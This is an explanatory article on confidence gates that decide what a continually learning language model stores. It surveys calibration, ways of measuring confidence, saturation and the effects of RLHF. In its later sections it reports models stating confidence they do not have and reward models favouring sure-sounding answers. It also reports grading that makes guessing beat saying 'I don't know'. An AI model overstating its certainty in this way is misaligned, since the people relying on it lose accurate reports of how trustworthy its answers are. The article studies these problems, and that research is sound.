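# Using a language model's confidence to decide what it should learn

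## What a confidence gate is

A language model that keeps learning after its release needs a rule for what to keep. A confidence gate is about the simplest such rule. The system keeps a candidate answer or claim only if the model's confidence in it reaches a set threshold. Suppose a company uses an assistant to answer questions about its supplier contracts, and an employee asks how much notice one supplier must get. The assistant reads the contract, answers 60 days, and reports 95% confidence. The employee gets this answer either way, but the gate decides whether the system also stores it so that the assistant can use it next month without reopening the contract. The system stores the answer if the threshold is 90%, but not if it is 97%. The gate takes almost no work to run because nobody rechecks the contract, but this also means that its decisions are only as reliable as the model's reported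 confidence.

The procedure runs as follows:

1. The system forms a candidate, meaning a single statement it could keep ("this supplier needs 60 days' notice").
2. It obtains a confidence score between 0 and 1, for instance from the probabilities the model gave its own words, or by asking the model for a number.
3. It compares the score with the threshold.
4. If the score reaches the threshold, the system commits the candidate, which means making it lasting. If not, the system discards the candidate or defers the decision.

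*ConsistencyGate* (2026) follows this almost exactly, using the average of several ratings the model gives the candidate as its score. Deferring usually means asking someone. In *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), the agent keeps a value that scores below 0.6 out of memory and asks the user a clarifying question at the next suitable moment.

Many systems have no confidence gate. *When to Remember, When to Abstain* (Owolabi, Gupta and Wang, 2026) reports that pipelines that fill an assistant's memory from a user's existing content store every claim they extract by default. Other systems filter on something besides confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a rule that stores whatever scores high on importance. One of its measures of importance is surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave an event, which is close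 to the reverse of a confidence gate. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026) does use confidence, but only as one of five weighted scores that are added together, so a doubtful claim can still be stored if it is useful and new.

The system can commit a candidate to the model's weights or to an external memory. To commit it to the weights, the system trains the model on the candidate as if it were correct, which changes the weights used to produce every later answer. To commit it to memory, the system writes text into a store that the model searches later, without changing the weights. A person can read and delete a memory entry, but can't do the same with the weights because they don't contain separate entries.

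Candidates also differ in origin. Some are answers the model worked out, and for those, confidence ought to mean the chance that the answer is correct. Others are claims the model read or a user told it, and for those there are two chances to estimate, that the source supports the claim and that the source is right. For example, a model can be justifiably sure that a contract says 60 days even though the contract is out of date. Owolabi and colleagues measured only whether the source supported the claim. Their pipeline produced 4,715 claims from 100 invented user profiles, and a second language model judged about 92% of them to be supported. Without a gate, roughly eight of every hundred claims written to memory would therefore be unsupported.

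### Why a wrong commitment costs more than a wrong reply

A wrong reply does damage once, and the person who gets it may notice the error. If the model learns that error, it will repeat it whenever a later task relies on it, and by then the error will look like an established fact.

*Hippo* (2026) describes an agent that had to find repositories on GitLab, a code-hosting site, that a user had contributed to and that had more than 100 stars. The correct answer was "N/A". The software that wrote the agent's memory had access to that answer, and it stored a lesson advising the agent to return N/A if no repository passed the threshold. The agent then retrieved the lesson on three related tasks. It returned N/A on all three, though the correct answers named repositories, and it failed each task in all eight attempts. A later version of the software stored a procedure instead (open the project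 list, sort by stars, check the counts), and the agent then succeeded on the same three tasks in all eight attempts. The developers had changed two things at once, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered. The answer behind the bad lesson was right, so a gate that scored only the answer would have had no basis for rejecting the lesson.

*StateWise* (2026) isolates the effect of one bad record more carefully, by changing a single memory record across 150 cases and holding everything else fixed. The wrong record substantially lowered task completion and led to unsafe actions. Deleting it reduced the harm, but performance stayed much closer to the level with the wrong record than to the level with the correct one, because the agent lacked information it needed. This is evidence against strict gates as well as lax ones, since a gate that rejects a true claim also leaves the agent with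 missing information.

Stored errors can also lead to new ones. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) calls this error propagation when a wrong record influences a new run and the system then stores that run too. AgentDriver, a driving agent, immediately performed worse when it stored its own runs than when it stored the correct run each time. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes error propagation from what it calls reproduction, in which an old error influences a newly written general lesson. Deleting the original record then no longer removes the mistake.

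### Calibration, discrimination and temperature

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. Perfect calibration means that this holds at every level of confidence. No finite set of answers can establish that exactly, so the usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

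$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share of them that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}$ is their average confidence. The best possible ECE is zero. Because ECE is an average, it can hide a large gap between accuracy and confidence in a bin that holds few answers. This matters for a gate with a high threshold, which uses only the top bins. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also give the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin.

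Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than random ranking, and 1 is perfect.

Calibration and discrimination can come apart. The table shows three made-up models that each answer 100 questions and get 80 right.

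| Model | Right answers at each confidence level | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC | What a gate at 0.95 admits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident but ranks well | 76 of 80 at 0.99; 4 of 20 at 0.97 | 0.986 | 0.186 | 0.875 | 100 answers, 20 wrong |
| Same confidence for everything | 80 of 100 at 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |
| Confidence unrelated to correctness | 40 of 50 at 0.95; 40 of 50 at 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 50 answers, 10 wrong |

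The overconfident model has the worst ECE of the three, and a gate at 0.95 doesn't reduce its share of wrong answers. At 0.98, however, the gate admits 80 answers with only 4 wrong, which lowers that share from 20% to 5%. The model that gives 0.80 to every answer has a perfect ECE but is useless for gating, since any threshold admits all of its answers or none. The last model is the most worrying, because its average confidence matches its accuracy exactly and the gate seems to work, rejecting half the answers. Yet one in five of the admitted answers is wrong, the same as with no gate, and no other threshold improves on that.

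So a gate needs discrimination first. Calibration also matters, because it lets someone choose a threshold and know roughly what error rate to expect without checking a batch of answers by hand each time.

Temperature is a single number that scales a model's confidence up or down overall. A model computes a raw score for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities, and temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by a number $T$ before the conversion. As Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, set out, this is the same as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so that they sum to 1. With $T = 2$ on a yes/no question, 90% becomes 75%, 97% becomes 85% and 99% becomes 91%. (People also use temperature to control how random a model's text is. The operation is the same, but in that use they set the number by taste.)

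Changing the temperature doesn't change which answer is most probable, so accuracy stays the same. On yes/no questions, the order of confidence across questions doesn't change either, so applying a gate after scaling is equivalent to applying one before scaling with a different threshold. With more than two possible answers, the order can change, because confidence after scaling also depends on the probabilities of the less likely answers. Mattei and Loureiro trace the method to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 described probabilities with the right general pattern but the wrong spread. Temperature can correct the spread, but it can't correct a wrong pattern, such as that of the model whose confidence is unrelated to correctness.

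Developers choose $T$ by taking a set of questions with known answers and picking the value that makes the model's probabilities fit those answers best. If the model happens to get every question right, the best fit is a temperature of zero, which means complete certainty about everything. This is more likely when the set is small.

Overall calibration also doesn't guarantee calibration within groups of questions. A model could be right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, but on 95% of those in geography and 65% of those in medicine. A gate with a single threshold would then let through more medical errors than its owner expects. Kurbucz (2026), in *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding*, points out that the common recalibration methods are designed only to improve overall calibration.

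### Where the rule comes from

Confidence gates are older than language models. They come from semi-supervised learning, where a developer has a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The results below are from that earlier work and are included for their ideas.

In *Pseudo-Label*, Lee (2013) trained a network to read handwritten digits. For each unlabelled image, Lee took the class to which the network gave the highest probability, called it a pseudo-label, and trained on it as if it were the true label. Lee set no confidence threshold and used every pseudo-label, but gave them a weight that started at zero and rose slowly, so that the earliest ones did little harm. With 600 labelled images, the error rate fell from 8.57% to 5.03%.

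A model that generates its own training targets can give them too much weight, a danger that Tarvainen and Valpola (2017) called "confirmation bias" in *Mean teachers are better role models*. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, defined it as overfitting to the network's own incorrect pseudo-labels. The network predicts a wrong label, trains on it, becomes more confident in it, and is then harder to correct. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, plain pseudo-labelling with 4,000 labelled images gave an error rate of 11.40%. Training on blends of two images and their labels, which lowers a network's confidence, cut that to 7.16%. With only 500 labelled images, the error rate with blending was still 32.10%, and the researchers had to guarantee a minimum number of truly labelled images in every training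 step.

The fixed threshold became standard with Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*. Their system looks at a lightly altered image and keeps the pseudo-label only if the top class has a probability of at least 0.95 (0.7 on the larger ImageNet collection). It then trains the network to give the same label to a heavily distorted copy. They also reported what different thresholds let in by the end of training, on one CIFAR-10 run with 250 labelled images per setting:

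| Threshold | Pseudo-labels admitted | Share of admitted that were wrong | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 6.39% | 6.40% |
| 0.95 | 98.13% | 3.47% | 4.84% |
| 0.99 | 92.14% | 2.06% | 5.05% |

Raising the confidence threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 gave cleaner labels and a very slightly worse classifier, though on a single split the difference could easily be noise. FixMatch also trained on its 250 true labels throughout, while a deployed assistant often has no true labels to train on.

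Thresholds of 0.9 or 0.95 remain typical, and Kurbucz describes the theoretical case for them as heuristic. Vishwakarma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Confidence and Thresholds in Pseudolabeling-based SSL*, wrote that work on choosing thresholds had largely failed to address the underlying overconfidence. Newer methods adjust the threshold during training or set one per class. They still discard useful images, because the images a threshold rejects tend to lie near the boundary between classes, where a classifier has most to learn. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning*, put selected rejects back into training with corrected labels, and average error fell in all 30 combinations of method and dataset they tried. Putting them back with their original labels gave worse results than leaving them out.

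Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) brought the idea to large language models in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*. They had a model with 540 billion parameters write 32 solutions to each training question, took the most common final answer, and trained the model on every solution that reached it, without checking any solution against a known correct answer. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. This wasn't strictly a gate, because it set no minimum level of agreement. If the most common answer came from only 10 of the 32 solutions, those 10 were still used for training. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that the most common answer could be wrong, but relied on their finding that fewer solutions tended to agree on it when it was. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) lists data selection as one of four parts of a self-improving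 system, and its definition of "self" allows for outside verifiers and reward models.

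## How a model's confidence is measured

A confidence gate compares a numerical measure of the model's confidence with a threshold. Developers get this number in five main ways. They can read the probability the model gave its own words, read the probability it gives "True" when asked whether its answer is correct, ask it to state its confidence as a number, count how often it repeats the answer, or train a small classifier on its internal activations. These methods often give different results for the same answer.

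Suppose a user asks when the Suez Canal opened and a model replies, "It opened in 1869." The example below applies the first four methods to this answer, using invented numbers.

### The probability of the words

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer $s$ to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its $N$ tokens. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

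$$\log P(s \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Here $s_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before the $i$-th. This measure needs no extra computation, because the model already computes these probabilities as it writes. However, it only works if the provider reveals them, and some don't.

Suppose the model gave "It" a probability of 0.60, "opened" 0.90, "in" 0.98, "1869" 0.85 and the full stop 0.95. The product is 0.43. More than half of the loss comes from "It", because the model could just as well have begun with "The canal", a choice that has nothing to do with the date. Sequence probability measures how likely the exact wording was, which depends only partly on whether the claim is true.

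If the possible answers form a fixed list, developers can divide the probability of the chosen answer by the total probability of all the answers on the list. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) found that this raised AUROC by up to 33.1% on classification tasks.

Length is another problem. Each extra token multiplies the score by a number below 1, so long answers score low even when they are right. The usual remedy, length normalisation, averages the log-probabilities instead of adding them:

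$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)\right)$$

Averaging per token gives the Suez answer 0.84 instead of 0.43. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) note in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that this method has had some practical success but has little theoretical justification. It can also overcorrect for length. In tests by Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, longer outputs looked less certain when measured by raw sequence probability and more certain when measured by per-token averages. Translation quality barely depends on length, so both trends are errors there.

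In maths, however, longer solutions are wrong more often. *TokUR* (2025) reports that length normalisation lowered the AUROC of log-likelihood on three sets of maths problems, and that length alone was a competitive signal when shorter solutions were counted as more certain. A gate that uses raw probability will therefore tend to commit short claims and reject long ones, while a gate that uses the average per token may do the opposite.

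### The probability of "True"

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, proposed a reading called P(True). The developer shows the model the question with the proposed answer, asks whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False, and reads the probability of "(A)" as the next token. Since the choice of words is now fixed, the many ways of phrasing an answer no longer dilute the score. Xie and colleagues use Yes and No, and rescale the two probabilities so that they sum to 1:

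$$\text{confidence} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

If the model gives "Yes, 1869 is correct" a probability of 0.72 and "No" 0.18, the confidence is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.80. The check takes little compute because it needs only one more pass through the model to produce a single token, but it also requires access to token probabilities. It measures how the model rates a claim it reads, using the same weights that produced the claim.

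Kadavath and colleagues tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on tasks including trivia, arithmetic and programming. The models had not been through preference training, because preference training can distort these probabilities. Answers that the largest model scored above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. Without worked examples in the prompt, calibration was poor and typical scores were close to 0.5. Adding examples made the scores reasonably well calibrated but improved AUROC much less. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, mainly on tasks with short answers.

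In their experiments, models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from small models than when they came from large ones. Models also tended to rate their own answers as plausible. Both results complicate the use of a gate, because a gate always deals with the model's own answers or its own reading of a source.

P(True) works on newer models without worked examples. Xie and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on maths problems and trivia, and AUROC ranged from 0.686 to 0.863. Calibration was much worse. On trivia questions without a source text, ECE ranged from 0.181 to 0.411 because the scores clustered near 0 or 1.

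Researchers also use the name P(True) for other measures. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes a version in which researchers ask the model the same true-or-false question several times and calculate the share of "True" replies. Other researchers use the name for a probability that the model writes down, which is a stated number.

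### A stated number

The simplest method is to ask the model to follow its answer with a confidence from 0 to 100. This takes only a few extra tokens and works with any model that returns text. But if the model states 95 for the Suez answer, that number is also generated text and may not match the model's internal probabilities. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, tried to predict the stated number from the average token log-probability and found almost no usable relationship.

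Stated confidence became popular after *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared it with other measures of confidence on five chat models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. On trivia questions from TriviaQA, stated confidence had the lower ECE for all five models. ChatGPT's ECE fell from 0.140 to 0.068, and GPT-4's from 0.078 to 0.024. Asking for several candidate answers, each with a probability, helped further. On science questions, ChatGPT's ECE fell from 0.234 with one guess to 0.065 with four. Having the model reason step by step first did not help.

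Tian and colleagues mostly couldn't see the models' internal probabilities, so they estimated them by sampling ten answers and counting how often the most common one came up. People often cite their result as evidence that stated confidence beats internal probabilities, but it mostly compares stated confidence with agreement among sampled answers.

The advantage was also mainly in calibration. The paper separately measured how accurate the most confident answers were as coverage grew, and on TriviaQA sampling did better for three of the five models, including GPT-4. A gate depends first on how well confidence ranks answers, so the headline result is less relevant to gates than it seems.

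### Agreement among sampled answers

A developer can also ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the generation, and count how many of the $K$ answers match the most common answer $\hat{a}$:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{a}]$$

If seven of ten answers are 1869, two are 1867 and one is 1859, agreement is 0.70. The method needs only the model's text output, but generating $K$ answers takes $K$ times as much computation as generating one, which is a large amount for models that write long reasoning before each answer.

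Matching is easy for dates and hard for sentences. "It opened in 1869" and "The canal's opening was in 1869" differ as text but make the same claim. Farquhar and colleagues deal with this through semantic entropy, which they compute as follows:

1. Sample several answers, ten in their main experiments.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A second model checks whether one answer implies another and the other way round, and if both hold, they go in the same group.
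3. Add up the probability of each group $c$ and compute the entropy over the groups:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x)$$

When token probabilities aren't available, the share of answers in each group can replace $P(c \mid x)$, and Farquhar and colleagues found that this worked about as well. For the Suez example, the entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed, so dividing the entropy by 2.30 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a confidence of 0.65.

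Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for an entropy that ignored meaning. But its grouping of answers can go wrong. One model, asked when a television service launched, sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The method treated these as different answers and flagged the model as uncertain.

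Agreement measures how often a model gives the same answer when it is randomly sampled several times on the same question. This detects guesses, but an error that the model makes every time gets a perfect score.

The invented answer about the canal now has six scores:

| Reading | Score | Gate at 0.75 | Gate at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.43 | rejects | rejects |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.84 | commits | rejects |
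| P(True) | 0.80 | commits | rejects |
| Stated number | 0.95 | commits | commits |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.70 | rejects | rejects |
| Semantic entropy, rescaled | 0.65 | rejects | rejects |

A threshold set for one measure of confidence therefore can't be reused for another. If a developer set a threshold of 0.90 for the model's stated confidence and then switched to sequence probability, the gate would reject nearly everything longer than a few words.

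Measures of confidence differ in how they rank answers as well as in scale, so a new threshold alone would not make them agree. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested five Qwen2.5 models and found a rank correlation of only 0.086 between stated confidence and the output of a classifier trained on activations.

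### A probe on internal activations

While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from this list, $h$, whether an answer is right. It is usually a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid h) = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1, and the developer fits $w$ and $b$ on answers already labelled right or wrong. Running a probe takes almost no compute, but building one requires access to the model's internals, so outside developers can't build one for a closed model. The probe measures whatever in the activations correlated with correctness in the training examples.

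Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained probes on 11 models and got AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.97 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The probes far outperformed P(True) and semantic entropy on these questions, but only matched them on ordinary ones. The probes classified ready-made right and wrong answers, so the results don't show how well they would work on answers the models wrote themselves.

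Probes also transfer badly between datasets. When Cho and colleagues trained probes on one dataset, they scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on others. Training on several datasets together raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91. Kadavath and colleagues had found a similar problem when they trained a 52-billion-parameter model, with an added output, to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. When trained only on trivia, the model had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but 0.624 on school maths problems.

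Ghosh and colleagues point to one possible reason. They trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree, and compared each probe with a classifier given only the words of the question. In 9 of 11 tests on factual recall, the probe at the earliest layer where it worked did no better than the classifier. Such a probe may have learned only which kinds of question are hard. This matters a lot for a system that keeps learning, because the questions it receives will drift away from those the probe was trained on.

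### Which reading ranks answers best

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested three of these methods on 100 TriviaQA questions with DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement between the model's answer and three further answers. For four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight, all three further answers made the same mistake.

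Those error counts are the study's weak point. With only nine wrong answers, moving one from the bottom of the ranking to the top changes the AUROC by 0.11. Three samples also allow only four agreement scores, so many answers tie. The answer key was unreliable too. Meyer and colleagues checked every apparent error by hand, found that seven were correct answers, and dropped one disputed question. Without that check, the seven correct answers would have counted as confident errors.

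A much larger comparison points the same way but shows a smaller gap. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open reasoning models on about 13,600 questions from 17 tasks. The table gives average AUROC:

| Signal | Answers sampled | Maths | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
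| Stated numbers, averaged | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Average of stated number and agreement | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Average of stated number and agreement | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

For the same number of samples, stated confidence does better than agreement on average, though not on every task. On law questions with eight samples, for example, agreement scored 0.668 and stated confidence 0.594. Combining both signals with two samples does better than using either one alone with eight. Meyer and colleagues had found no reliable gain from combining them, but they had so few errors to work with that they could easily have missed a gain.

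Ghosh and colleagues ranked the signals differently from Del and colleagues. On 842 questions with all the signals available, agreement among ten answers separated right answers from wrong ones about twice as well as stated confidence (measured by how far accuracy varies between confidence levels) and somewhat better than a probe. Agreement had the worst ECE of the three, at 0.068 against 0.033 for stated confidence, so anyone choosing by ECE would have picked stated confidence, the weakest signal. Their models were small and did not do extended reasoning, unlike those of Del and colleagues, which is probably the main reason the rankings differ.

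The ranking of confidence methods can also depend on how they are scored. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used 50 hard science questions. Agreement correlated best with correctness, but stated confidence gave fewer errors across levels of coverage. The differences were well within the margin of error.

No confidence measure is best in every case. For a reasoning model, current evidence suggests that sampling two answers, each with a stated confidence, gives the best balance of accuracy and compute. For a small model that doesn't reason at length, agreement between sampled answers is the safer choice. In both cases, the developer has to test the measure on the model and the kind of question the gate will handle.

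### Sensitivity to wording

A model's stated confidence depends on how the request is worded. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for a confidence score again, once in different words and once by asking for the chance that the answer was wrong. Scores changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, which moved between 4% and 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. A gate at that threshold would have reversed its decisions on those answers because of phrasing alone.

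Bigger changes in format affect measured confidence more. Ghosh and colleagues asked models to give a number from 0 to 100, to choose one of five labels such as "certain" or "mostly guessing", and to decide whether to answer or pass when a wrong answer lost two points. They had set a rank correlation of 0.60 as the minimum for treating the formats as one measure, but the highest they found was 0.247. When models had stated a confidence of 90 or more, they still passed 26.8% of the time.

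*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) found a similar effect in one model on questions where it should have expressed uncertainty. The model expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain and 80% when it gave a number, which is the format a gate needs.

A badly chosen format for reporting confidence can make a model's answers less accurate. Cacioli asked seven small models to pick one of ten confidence classes instead of giving a percentage. Five of them had an accuracy below 5% on trivia, compared with 59% to 76% when they gave percentages.

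### Ties and saturation

Confidence saturates when most answers get the same few high scores. In Cacioli's percentage test, an average of 91.7% of answers had a confidence of 95 or more. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, 13,121 of 15,000 stated confidence scores were 90 or above.

Larger commercial models do this too. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models and found that each one's three most common confidence scores accounted for between 78% and 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a score of 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those. Even a gate set at 100, the strictest possible threshold, would admit about two-thirds of this model's answers, and roughly one in five of those would be wrong.

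When several answers have the same confidence score, a threshold must admit or reject them together. GPT-5.2 stated exactly 95 for 42.1% of questions, so changing its gate from "at least 95" to "above 95" would remove 42.1% of all candidates. The handling of ties also changed the results of a screening test in an earlier draft of *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026). The test split each model's confidence scores at the median, and 31 of 33 models passed when scores equal to the median counted as high. When those scores counted as low, 28 of the 33 failed. The later version uses fixed cut points instead and recommends testing at the threshold the system will use.

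AUROC can hide the problem because it still reflects any ranking information in the answers outside the block. Cacioli's models had AUROCs from 0.527 to 0.683, all above chance, but only because of the small share of answers below the ceiling. Temperature scaling can't fix this, because it gives equal scores the same new value and so cannot rank answers that were tied.

Saturation is less of a problem for token probabilities. P(True) scores of 0.9991 and 0.9998 are both close to certainty, but a developer can still rank them and set a threshold between them. This works only if the software keeps enough detail. Xie and colleagues read only the 20 most probable tokens, so the score became exactly 1 whenever "No" was not among them.

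When a model states its confidence as a number, a coarser scale helps a little. Dai and Wang found that the confidence of every model they tested tracked its correctness better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 did not spread the answers out, and the models kept giving numbers near the top.

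## How preference training changes confidence

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In instruction tuning, it learns to imitate example answers to requests. In preference training, it learns to produce responses that people prefer. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the chat model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call everything after pre-training "post-training".

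A confidence gate usually runs on a fully trained chat model, so its scores reflect whatever these later stages did to the model's confidence.

### The early evidence

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) used part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, to compare GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training. OpenAI took the probability that the model gave to each of the options A to D and checked how often options with that probability were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. Lost ability probably doesn't explain the change, because the two versions did about equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions.

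Expected calibration error (ECE) rose roughly tenfold, but at 0.074 it is still fairly low. OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about the training, so we can't tell from this result which stage caused the increase.

Kadavath and colleagues had done a quick experiment of this kind a year earlier, on an assistant they had trained with RLHF. Its calibration looked very poor, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed it on three different evaluations. On a yes/no question, that temperature turns 99% into 86% and 90% into 71%. Since the same temperature worked on all three evaluations, RLHF seemed to have made the model's probabilities more extreme in a fairly uniform way. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort confidence in ways that adjusting the temperature couldn't fix.

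### How rewards concentrate probability

Pre-training gives a model a reason to be calibrated. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose there is a group of questions that the model can't tell apart, and answer A is right for 70% of them and answer B for 30%. If the model gives A a probability of $p$, its average loss is

$$-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p),$$

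which is lowest at $p = 0.7$. Any other probability costs the model something.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) gives a more general version of this argument. If a model produces the responses it assigns a probability above some threshold more often than they occur in its training data, scaling their probabilities down would lower the loss, so a well-trained model should not have this mismatch. The argument covers only one threshold at a time, so it is weaker than a guarantee of low ECE.

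Reinforcement learning has a different optimum. If the model earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its average reward on the same questions is

$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p,$$

which is highest at $p = 1$. The model does best by always answering A, and it then gives a probability of 100% to an answer that is right 70% of the time.

Developers usually limit this effect by penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible result is

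$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for response $y$. If the reward happens to rise in step with the old log-probability, so that $r(y) = c\log p_{\text{old}}(y)$, the new probability is proportional to the old one raised to the power $1 + c/\beta$. This is exactly a change of temperature, and a temperature of $1 + c/\beta$ reverses it. If the reward depends on something else, such as how sure a response sounds, no temperature can fully reverse the change.

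### Reward models that prefer confident wording

Reward models do seem to favour responses that sound sure. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this with pairs of responses from RewardBench, a collection in which one response in each pair is labelled as better. They added an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10, then attached a random number to each response, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). They ran four comparisons:

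1. With no numbers attached, the reward models mostly preferred the better response.
2. When both copies of the same good response appeared, one with a high number and one with a low number, the models consistently preferred the high number.
3. They did the same with two copies of a bad response.
4. When the better response had the low number and the worse response had the high one, the models chose the worse response much more often than before.

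The main test used a reward model built for RLHF and a chat model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and the trained model can also score responses.

It is less clear how much of this bias reaches the chat model. On CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, preference-trained models gave mostly high confidence scores, while the versions from before that training gave a wider spread. Leng and colleagues then ran RLHF on two small models and got mixed results, though they concluded that it made calibration worse. For Llama3-8B, ECE fell in 9 of 12 comparisons, and AUROC rose in six and fell in six. On school maths with step-by-step reasoning, ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257 while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. These two changes are about the same size, so the model's confidence probably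 hardly changed.

However, the prompts in that training never asked for a confidence score, so the reward model had no scores to reward. Leng and colleagues also trained a version with the same reward model but asked for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. The table shows Llama3-8B's results when it answered without step-by-step reasoning. SciQ is a set of science exam questions.

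| Version | SciQ ECE | SciQ AUROC | CommonsenseQA ECE | CommonsenseQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 0.093 | 0.607 | 0.208 | 0.589 |
| After RLHF, no requests for confidence | 0.068 | 0.651 | 0.173 | 0.582 |
| After RLHF, some requests for confidence | 0.096 | 0.505 | 0.222 | 0.511 |

When the reward model could see confidence scores, the chat model's scores lost nearly all their ability to rank answers, although ECE ended up only slightly higher than before RLHF. This is the study's most worrying result for a gate, because no threshold on those scores would separate right answers from wrong ones. The effect was weaker on the other model, Mistral-7B, whose AUROC fell from 0.588 to 0.544 on SciQ and rose very slightly on CommonsenseQA.

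### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace overconfident answers to the way developers grade models. Suppose a test asks for a stranger's birthday and gives 1 point for the right date and 0 for anything else. A random guess scores 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. They show that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know" when its confidence is low.

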